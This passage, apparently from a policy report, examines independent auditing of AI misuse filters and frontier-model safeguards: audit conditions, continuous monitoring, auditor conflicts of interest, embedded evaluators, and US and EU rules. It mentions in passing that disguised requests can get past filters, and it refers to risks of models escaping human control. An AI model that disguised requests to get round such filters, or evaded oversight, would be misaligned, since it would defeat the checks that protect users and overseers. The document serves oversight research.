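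The conditions need to distinguish between changes. If every change voided the conclusion, a developer that updated its filter weekly would never have a valid audit for long, and might put off improvements to keep one. If only major new versions counted, a dozen small changes could add up to a different filter. For filter 8, the auditor could attach these conditions:

| Event | Effect on the conclusion | How the auditor finds out |
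|---|---|---|
| Someone raises the flagging score above 0.8, or any public route bypasses the filter | Void from that moment | Attested settings, traffic counts, weekly test conversations |
| The developer retrains or replaces the filter | Void until the new version misses at most one of 473 fresh tests | Fingerprint of the filter's weights |
| The developer adds a language, an app or a tool | Does not cover the addition until the auditor has tested it | Release notes, fingerprint of the tool list |
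| The developer replaces model 4.2 | Suspended until a new test, because the filter also reads the model's answers | Fingerprint of the model's weights |
| Someone publishes a new way to disguise requests | Suspended after 14 days unless the auditor has tested it | Security research, incident reports |
| The developer lowers the flagging score | Stands for misses; the auditor recounts false alarms | Attested settings |
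| The developer moves the same software to new servers | Stands if fingerprints and test scores match | Change log |
| Records from June turn out to be false | Withdrawn, for June as well | Interviews, whistleblowers, later audits |
| Six months pass | Void | Calendar |

The developer would have to report each event on the list within a day, and the auditor would publish the current status where customers can see it. Otherwise a hospital could keep relying on a void conclusion for months. The auditor should also report every attempt at the 473 tests, including the failed ones.

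### Continuous monitoring

A yearly audit can leave a change undetected for almost a year, while automated checks that run continuously find it within hours or days. Fingerprints and attested settings reveal a raised threshold almost at once, but they can't show that attackers have learned to get past an unchanged filter. The auditor needs a steady supply of test conversations to detect that.

Suppose the auditor sends 20 tests a day and investigates whenever the filter misses two or more. If the filter normally misses 1 in 200, this raises a false alarm once or twice a year. If a fault makes it miss 1 in 5, the auditor has a 93% chance of noticing the same day. But if the miss rate rises only to 1 in 50, twice the claimed limit, an alarm will take about 17 days on average. More tests would shorten the wait, but they would also give the developer more examples to train on, so the auditor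 has to keep writing new ones.

Automated checks find only what somebody thought to measure. The daily tests would not reveal, for example, that reviewers had started closing flags without reading them. Auditors have to learn this from interviews and case records, which takes weeks and is reasonable to do once a year. Brundage and colleagues also propose reviews after major events, so auditors would not have to wait until the following June to examine a serious incident in July.

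## Checking the auditor: independence, competence and freedom to publish

A hospital that relies on an audit can't check the auditor's work any better than it could check the developer's claim. It needs reason to believe the auditor wanted to find faults, had the skill to find them, and was free to report them.

### How auditors go wrong

Developers usually choose and pay their auditors. An auditor who wants to keep a client can turn a bad result into a good one without lying, by accepting the developer's explanation of an odd result too readily or by choosing slightly easier tests.

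Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $200,000 a year from auditing the invented misuse filter and expects the developer to renew the contract four times. An adverse opinion would probably cost the auditor those renewals, worth $800,000. If a false report has a 10% chance of being exposed, the penalty would have to exceed $8 million for honesty to be more profitable. If the chance is 50%, the penalty would only have to exceed $1.6 million. Heavy penalties therefore achieve little unless somebody also checks auditors' work.

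An auditor may also have helped design the system it audits. If a firm recommended the filter's flagging threshold last year and found this year that it was too high, the firm would have to admit its own mistake. Desai considers this a reason to scrutinise an evaluator's objectivity. The same concern applies to AIUC, whose staff help suppliers close gaps before certifying their AI agents.

Auditors who take no fee may still need things from the developer. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment from Anthropic for assessing AI research there but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. Access to the developer matters more than free use of its models. Buck wrote in an online discussion that Redwood doesn't depend much on official relationships with developers and could survive losing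 them. An organisation that mainly reviews companies' confidential material would find that much harder.

An unskilled auditor can produce the same clean report as a lenient one. An auditor who doesn't know how attackers disguise their requests will send plainly worded ones, which the invented filter nearly always catches. Auditors also have to protect what they learn, because an auditor that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models, and in the other, attackers searched METR's public-facing systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

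### The Gujarat experiment

Some of the best evidence on auditors' conflicts of interest comes from environmental audits of factories. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) reported a two-year experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plants in the study hired and paid private firms to do the audits.

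Gujarat already had several safeguards that people now propose for AI. Audit teams needed a new certificate from the regulator every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and auditors caught filing inaccurate reports could lose their certificates. The system still worked badly. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

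The researchers worked with the regulator on a sample of 473 plants. They randomly put about half of them under a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
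4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. At those plants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed pollution below the legal limit. Many were just below it, where they would probably attract less attention. Under the new system, such false readings were 80% less common, which implies a rate of about 6%.

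Some firms worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported more truthfully at the plants under the new one. This suggests that the improvement came from the change in incentives rather than from honest firms replacing dishonest ones.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary) lower at plants under the new system. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit and now had more reliable reports.

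Since the researchers made all the changes together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without repeat checks, a plant could pay its assigned auditor on the side, and without random assignment, auditors would still win business through a reputation for leniency.

### What carries over to AI

The failure of Gujarat's old system is probably the most useful lesson for AI. Certificates and limits on repeat work did not keep auditors honest while plants could choose who audited them, and that incentive is not specific to pollution.

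Repeat checks may work better on a filter than on a factory. A factory's emissions change between visits, so two honest auditors can get different readings, but an unchanged filter's scores should match. A second auditor could rerun a random 200 of the first auditor's 1,000 tests. If the first auditor had recorded ten misses as catches, the second would have about an 89% chance of rerunning at least one of them (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

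This would not expose an auditor who chose easy tests and reported the results accurately. Gujarat's auditors had less opportunity to do that, because the rules specified which pollutants to measure and everyone used the same technology and procedures. AI auditors have no such standard, so the second auditor would also have to judge whether the first one's tests were hard enough, and two competent people may disagree about that.

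Random assignment requires enough interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 private audit firms working in the first year of the experiment. Far fewer organisations can test the most advanced AI, and they specialise, so a random draw might assign biologists to test a filter for cyberattacks.

Gujarat also had a regulator that could close a plant or cut off its electricity, so plant owners had reason to fear a truthful report. A bad report from a voluntary AI audit may have no consequences. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Bogen wants tools such as an obligation to fix the faults testers find and channels for telling affected outsiders about failed checks.

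### Remedies and their costs

Few of the possible remedies exist for AI audits, and each has a cost.

| Remedy | Main cost or weakness | Status for AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of payments and ties | Cheap, but leaves the conflict in place | Voluntary; METR publishes some of its own |
| Cooling-off period between working for a developer and auditing it | Shrinks a small pool of experts | No common rule |
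| Payment from a central fund | Someone has to raise the money, and whoever controls it gains influence | No common fund; some evaluators take no fees from developers |
| Assignment by a third party | Poor matches of expertise; developers must admit people they didn't choose | Not in general use |
| Second audits of a sample | About a fifth more testing if the sample is 20% | No routine scheme |
| Accreditation | Fees and paperwork; may test the wrong skills | Available for audits of management systems |
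| Shared standard for evaluators | Weak without enforcement | Voluntary |
| Licensed verification organisations | Licence holders may compete on leniency | Mostly at the proposal stage |
| Inspector of auditors | Needs a law, permanent staff and funding | None |

Disclosure is the easiest place to start. Desai wants assessors to disclose relevant commercial relationships before work begins, document how they manage conflicts, and face independent quality review. Desai, whose firm sells such assessments, also calls for minimum qualifications. These proposals are ordinary practice in accounting. But disclosure alone is weak. In Gujarat everyone knew who paid the auditors, yet the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable.

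Organisations that certify companies' management of AI against ISO/IEC 42001 can be accredited under ISO/IEC 42006, a 2025 standard. It builds on general rules for certifiers, under which people who have advised a client should normally wait two years before auditing it. But the standard covers only audits of management systems, so an accredited certifier may not know how to find the requests that a filter misses.

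The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has written a standard, AEF-1, that is closer to technical testing. It sets minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence and access, and for openness about the evaluation. The standard can help an evaluator refuse bad terms, because the evaluator can point to a rule that others follow. Adoption is voluntary, so it does less to stop an evaluator who is willing to accept such terms.

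The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) describes another proposal, which is to license independent verification organisations that could certify models against specific claims or requirements. A developer that could choose among them might look for the most lenient, as Gujarat's plants did among certified auditors, so a licensing system would also need repeat checks. The CDT warns that a poorly built system of outside assessment could overlook the most consequential risks and neglect the harms that affect people most, or even "do more to protect AI companies than people". That last outcome is more likely if a certificate also gives the developer a legal defence when its AI causes harm.

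In 2002, Congress responded to scandals such as Enron with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which put auditors of US public companies under the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). This private nonprofit corporation decides who may audit, inspects and investigates auditors, and imposes fines. Companies still choose and pay their auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the US financial regulator testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

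An AI version of the PCAOB could review the file from a finished audit of the filter to check whether the auditor's "disguised" requests were actually disguised. No organisation does this today. Rubio-Licht reports that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry standards body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers, but it would test models before release rather than inspect the auditors.

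### Embedding evaluators at Anthropic

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (September 2026), proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of finished models and of the process that trains them. He committed Anthropic to doing this immediately, whatever other companies did.

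The essay acknowledged that although Anthropic's safety reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). An evaluator inside the company can find things that nobody thought, or wanted, to report.

Two critics told Krywko that sharing an office with the staff could make evaluators less impartial. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, predicted that evaluators would go to staff drinks on Friday nights and come to see the staff almost as friends, making criticism harder. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

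This objection is hard to reconcile with Chiodo's other demand, that auditors have access to people above all. Evaluators who interview staff for months will get to know them even if they work off site. A company could limit the effect by rotating the evaluators, or by having colleagues who have never worked on site write the conclusion from the evaluators' evidence. With rotation, though, each new team has to learn the company's systems from the beginning.

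Amodei's precedent was banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. The blogger Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported the access as permanent, but without a law or a binding contract Anthropic can end it whenever it wants, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. Gyges is right about METR's lack of authority, though an evaluator that can only publish may still influence customers and lawmakers.

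*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, recommends that developers start with three subjects: the monitoring of AI agents used inside the company, the permissions and security controls on those agents, and the alignment of models. It also calls for continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for escalating serious concerns. A fixed timetable would make it harder for a developer to delay an awkward report.

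Anthropic has since put part of the proposal into practice. In October it announced that a METR team had begun working with the new access. It also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators and said it was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic's criteria say that evaluators should have expertise in assessing the most advanced models, hold no equity in the company they evaluate, and not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture has a partnership with Anthropic to help businesses use Claude. The partnership probably provides a small part of Accenture's income, but Desai wants assessors to disclose this kind of relationship.

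*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) includes embedded evaluators among five principles for a law on the most advanced AI. A law could answer much of Gyges's objection if it prevented developers from dismissing evaluators who reported bad news.

### Who controls the report

An auditor with full access is of little use to the public if the developer can edit the report. Krywko reports that, under Amodei's terms, evaluators may publish their findings. Under the same terms, Anthropic may redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable.

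Chiodo thinks a company whose first proposal includes a right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expects redaction to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Some redaction is unavoidable, and the dispute is mostly about the "proprietary" category, because a developer can call almost anything about its models proprietary.

Anthropic has given up some control since its earlier agreements with METR. It could have vetoed the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but it has no veto over the embedded team's risk analyses, according to 春夏冬. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company can still require the team to redact certain sensitive findings.

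METR's heavily redacted assessment of AI research at Anthropic shows how hard redactions are to judge. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to avoid helping other developers move faster. That serves both public safety and Anthropic's commercial interests, so an outsider can't tell which motivated a particular redaction. METR reduced the problem by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

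The redactions left public both METR's main conclusion, that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and its criticism of Anthropic's wording. Anthropic's public August report stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible, although Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was accurate but misleading, and METR could point this out because it had access to the private report.

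Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that publishing evaluators' judgments without the evidence behind them is not enough. Companies rarely make standard claims that evidence can clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control. In Cotra's view, the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on judgments whose basis others can't see. The argument is weaker for the invented filter, because readers don't need to see the 1,000 test conversations if the auditor describes how it wrote them and reports that the filter missed 204. Readers need the evidence more when experts could reasonably interpret it in different ways, as with much of what Anthropic redacted.

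An independent referee could help with disputed redactions by reading the full text and deciding whether publishing each passage would cause harm. This would slow publication and give one more person access to the secrets, but the developer would no longer decide whether its own redactions were justified.

### Ties between evaluators and AI companies

Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives consider existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. Critics have also singled out evaluators, including individuals at METR, for their ties to effective altruism. This movement tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members regard advanced AI as a grave danger.

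Curi gives examples of personal ties. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Another person left Anthropic to work at METR. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended, and it says it takes no funding from the leading AI companies. AI companies and safety officials say that the research community has always been small and that people who have worked at these companies are well suited to evaluating their models.

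METR's reply covers money and dates but not social ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from a shared research centre that also hosted some of those employees. Gyges, who quotes this disclosure, thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic if it followed the independence rules for accountants.

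Friends at a company might make an evaluator too lenient, while a prior belief that AI is extremely dangerous might make one too alarmed. METR's published work doesn't clearly show either bias. In 2026 it agreed with Anthropic's overall risk ratings but disputed much of the reasoning behind them. Using several auditors with different backgrounds and funding would be a better safeguard than searching for one with no ties. Large contractors such as Booz Allen already evaluate AI for clients, but they have a commercial interest in keeping those clients.

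### A shortage of auditors

METR did not set out to be the industry's auditor. In an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. It now has people inside Anthropic, partly because few others can do the work.

Bot Mutiny reports that the assessment of AI research at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff for eleven weeks, or roughly 28 weeks of one person's work. METR interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times, and the assessment covered only one subject at one company. If each of the six companies that promised the White House to hire an outside auditor wanted a permanent team the size of METR's at Anthropic, they would need 36 people in total. Chiodo's rule that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team would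 make that number much higher.

Money seems to be less of a constraint, at least for METR, which raised commitments of around $71 million in six months of 2026. At about $1 million for an audit at AAL-2, the second of the four assurance levels, that would pay for about 70 audits, although METR also has to fund its research. Most of the people who could carry them out work for the companies that need auditing. Hiring them brings in knowledge that is hard to get elsewhere, but also creates the ties that critics object to. A one-year cooling-off period would weaken those ties, but it would also keep recruits away from their former employer's systems when they know them best.

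Governments could pay to train more auditors. The European think tank interface wants the European Union's AI Office and member states to support outside assessors with grants and competitions, and to consider expanding governments' own evaluation bodies. Elon Musk has suggested that leading American and Chinese developers test one another's models. Rivals have the skills and no reason to be lenient, but they have reasons to exaggerate faults and to copy what they see.

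More staff would not help much without better methods. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has emphasised that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Repeatable tests would also make auditors easier to check, and less experienced auditors could run them. AI assurance is not yet an established profession, and *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) still called it an "emerging field".

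### Liability and legal protection

The threat of a lawsuit gives an auditor another reason to be careful. But the people who rely on an audit may find it hard to sue, because their contract, if they have one, is with the developer. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court held that a careless auditor was not liable for negligence to a lender that had relied on the accounts it approved, partly because any number of people might rely on the same accounts. Auditors could still be liable for fraud. Other courts allow negligence claims from a limited group that the auditor knew would use the report. A hospital that read a public report on the filter might therefore have no claim, while an insurer named in the audit contract might have one.

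Making auditors liable for everything would drive many of them away. If criminals used the assistant to cause $500 million of damage, no auditor could cover that from a $1 million fee, and few insurers would take the risk at an affordable price. A law could limit an auditor's liability for honest mistakes to several times the fee and set no limit for fraud or recklessness. It could also protect auditors who follow an accepted standard, once one exists.

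Auditors need protection from developers too. A developer that dislikes a report might threaten to sue for breach of confidentiality, even with a weak case, and a small nonprofit auditor may not be able to afford the defence. The contract can remove much of this risk by listing what the auditor may always publish: the audit's scope, its level of assurance, its conclusion, and any access the developer refused.

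Researchers who test public AI systems without a contract are in a weaker position. Many developers' terms of use prohibit attempts to get past safeguards, and researchers who try may lose their accounts or face legal threats. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* contrasts this with software security, where outside testers have legal protections, established ways to report flaws, and rewards for finding them. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, which helped run the same workshop on AI evaluations as Stanford HAI, also reported a need for legal protections.

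The usual proposal is a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith and report their findings responsibly. It would help outsiders check auditors as well as developers. If an auditor reported that the invented filter misses at most 1 in 100 harmful conversations, a researcher with an ordinary account could test that claim by sending 50 disguised harmful requests. If the assistant gave useful answers to several of them, the researcher would have a good reason to doubt the audit.

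## What laws and agreements require, and what mandatory audits have produced

No American law in force requires an outside audit of the safeguards on the most advanced AI models, called frontier models. California requires developers to publish their safety plans but not to have an outsider check them, and New York will do the same from January 2027. Illinois will require an outside audit from January 2028. Six companies have promised the White House to hire auditors sooner, and the European Union expects independent testing of the riskiest models before release.

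| | White House accord | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary | Law; audits start in January 2028 | Laws; in force from January 2026 and January 2027 | Law; the code is a voluntary way to comply |
| What outsiders examine | Controls on frontier models | Compliance with the rules on safety frameworks | Nothing compulsory | Models that pose systemic risk |
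| Criterion | None yet | The law and the developer's own framework | No outside check | Risk limits the developer sets under the code |
| Who examines | An independent auditor or evaluator, not defined further | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | Anyone the developer chooses to involve | Qualified independent evaluators; the regulator can also test |
| How often | Not specified | Every year | Not specified | Before release, with exceptions |
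| Access | Not specified | All materials reasonably necessary, unredacted | Not specified | Enough access, information and time to test the model |
| What becomes public | Not specified | A summary and a redacted report | The framework, and summaries of risk assessments | Summaries where necessary; full reports go to the regulator |
| After a bad finding | A board committee ensures that the company fixes the problem | Fines if the developer broke the law or its own framework | No audit finding; fines for breaking the framework | The regulator can demand changes, restrict the model or impose fines |
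| Must an outsider check that safeguards work? | Probably | Only if the framework promises a result | No | Yes, unless an exception applies |

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of checks that companies should set up:

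1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, both in training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls are operating as intended and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
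4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The internal team and the outside auditor seem to have different jobs. For the hypothetical misuse filter, the internal team could collect operating evidence, such as a month of logs and case records, and the outside auditor would have to measure the miss rate.

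But the accord doesn't define "working". An auditor who took it to mean only that the controls run consistently, as in a SOC 2 report, would repeat the internal team's check, and nobody would measure the miss rate. The companies' later promise is no clearer. They agreed in December to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, but monitoring a model over time is different from reaching a conclusion about its controls.

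The companies set these dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, whose chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor, and announce a roadmap for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

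An auditor hired on the deadline would therefore start work a month before the company must have standards to audit against. The auditor could wait for the standards or propose its own criteria, but a contract signed in December may limit the scope and the fee. The companies also "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by 31 January. Few auditors could finish even a limited examination by then, so the committees will probably rely mostly on the internal teams.

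The accord does not define the auditor's qualifications or independence, and Desai points out that it does not cover conflicts of interest either. It also provides no way to settle disputes. In Desai's example, an evaluator finds a serious security weakness in a model, and the developer disputes the finding or tries to narrow the scope. The board committee would presumably decide, and its members are responsible for the company's success as well as its safety.

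The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also plans a ten-person board on AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), so further oversight may follow. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

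### Illinois: a compulsory audit of compliance

In July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, the first American law to require audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but it requires audits only of those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

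Each of these large developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a written plan for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, protects its models from theft and handles risks from using them internally. The company decides what to promise on each. Once a year, an outside auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied" with these requirements.

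The audit can therefore be only as demanding as the framework. If the developer of the hypothetical filter promises only to review it every quarter, four proper reviews a year are enough to comply, whatever the miss rate. If the developer promised in its framework that the filter misses at most 1 in 100, the auditor would have to test that and would find the promise broken, so the developer has a reason to leave the number out.

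Other parts of the law limit this strategy a little. The framework must describe how the company uses outsiders to assess whether its safeguards work, so a company that promises regular outside tests has to arrange them. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

The invented filter might fall outside the audit. SB 315 counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping human control. If a person carries out a cyberattack using an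 assistant's advice, the assistant's contribution does not clearly fit any of these. The developer could include the filter in its framework, but the law probably doesn't require it to.

#### The auditor's independence, access and report

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. SB 315 does not require a break between advising a developer and auditing it, or limit how many years in a row the same auditor can serve.

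The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or hiring experts in frontier model safety. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that few organisations will qualify at first. Financial auditors may lack safety expertise, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or enough institutional independence. The law firm advises developers to start looking for an auditor now and to consider whether firms that do cybersecurity audits or SOC 2 reports could acquire the expertise by 2028.

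SB 315 entitles the auditor to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may forbid copying or note-taking. A ban on notes would make it hard to compare thousands of log entries or to defend a disputed finding later. The law doesn't mention interviews with staff or tests of the live system. An auditor who needs either should put it in the contract.

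The auditor's report must explain any material departures from the requirements, assess the company's internal controls in detail, and describe the methods and information the auditor used. It must also name the people involved and disclose their conflicts of interest. The law does not set a level of assurance, so these details would help a reader judge how thorough the audit was.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer may redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why. The Illinois attorney general, who enforces the law, can ask for the report, but that copy is subject to the same redactions, so the attorney general may not see the passages most relevant to deciding whether to sue.

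#### What follows a bad report

The attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer failed to have an audit, made a prohibited false statement, or did not comply with its own framework, but a bad report is not an offence in itself. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Private citizens cannot sue under the law.

A developer that skipped its first audit would risk a fine no larger than the estimated price of an AAL-2 audit, about $1 million. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum first fine is 0.2% of that revenue. Fear of bad publicity may influence developers more than the fine.

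A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Changing the framework is reasonable when a safeguard becomes outdated. But a company that expects to miss a target could lower the target before the audit, so auditors should compare every version in force during the year.

### California and New York: disclosure without an audit

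The Illinois law shares its definitions and basic structure with California's and New York's laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes how the Illinois law differs from these two as a move from relying on developers' own documents to having an independent party verify them.

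California and New York require large developers to describe in their frameworks how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. Latham & Watkins explains that the laws let each company describe its own commitment and do not require an audit. If a company writes that it uses outside testers "where appropriate", it has described its approach, but readers learn little about whether anyone has tested a particular filter.

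In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required yearly third-party audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The later SB 53 took a different approach, which its supporters call "trust but verify".

*Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Ziosi, 2026), sets out the case for this approach. Lawmakers may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. The law lets companies design their own safety practices, because they have much of the technical expertise, but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices. Government bodies can then verify the companies' claims.

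This is a good argument for not writing detailed technical rules too soon. A 2024 law listing the jailbreaks every filter must block would be close to useless by now. The argument is weaker against audits, because an auditor can check a company's own promises without the state deciding what they should be. Without audits, California depends on incident reports, whistleblowers and its own officials to discover that a published claim is false. These would probably not reveal the 20 conversations that the invented filter missed.

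Carnegie's report acknowledges part of this weakness. It describes SB 53 as a first step and concludes that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating AI and ensure that the state receives enough information about serious incidents. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Other contributors work at organisations that evaluate AI or study its governance.

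### The European Union: outside testing before release

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those that could cause large-scale harm. It presumes a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers must test these models (including by attacking them), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

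The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission in 2025, describes how a developer can meet these duties. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign have to show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

Under the code, both the company's own staff and qualified independent evaluators test a model before release. These tests can produce evidence of how well the safeguards work, which Illinois doesn't require. The two main exceptions let a developer skip outside testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if an early search fails to find qualified evaluators. Companies may use the second exception often because so few evaluators are available.

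The outside testers only evaluate the model, while the AI Office, part of the European Commission, judges whether the developer complied. The office can demand documents, ask for access to the model's source code, test the model itself or appoint independent experts. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €300 million, several hundred times the limit for a first violation in Illinois.

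### The dispute over licensing evaluators

None of these instruments requires evaluators to have a licence. In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which would not have required one either. The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress. Under the bill, the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said that this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

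Several states are moving in the other direction. Transparency Coalition, a campaign group that advised lawmakers on some of the states' measures, describes three of these measures. Virginia's HB 797 directs a state commission to recommend a system for licensing independent auditors, and legislators could consider the recommendation in early 2027. California's SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups on standards for auditors. A companion measure, AB 1405, creates a state register and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit.

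Where auditors need a licence, a regulator could suspend the licence of an auditor that approved the invented filter after sending it only plainly worded requests. The auditor would then lose all of its clients instead of one. If no licence is required, a firm with no relevant skill can call itself an evaluator, and a developer looking for an easy audit can hire it.

On the other hand, so few organisations can test frontier models that a slow or expensive licensing process might leave developers with nobody to hire. It could also shut out small nonprofits that do good work but can't afford the paperwork. A government could refuse to license an evaluator whose findings it disliked. Depending on how California defines an audit, its ban might affect academics who test public systems without the developer's consent.

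Licensing evaluators would probably achieve little without repeat checks, as with Gujarat's certified auditors. A national law could require evaluators to register, which is quick and cheap, and have regulators focus on checking a sample of their audits. If Congress overrode state laws without creating such checks, developers could have fewer obligations than they do now.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

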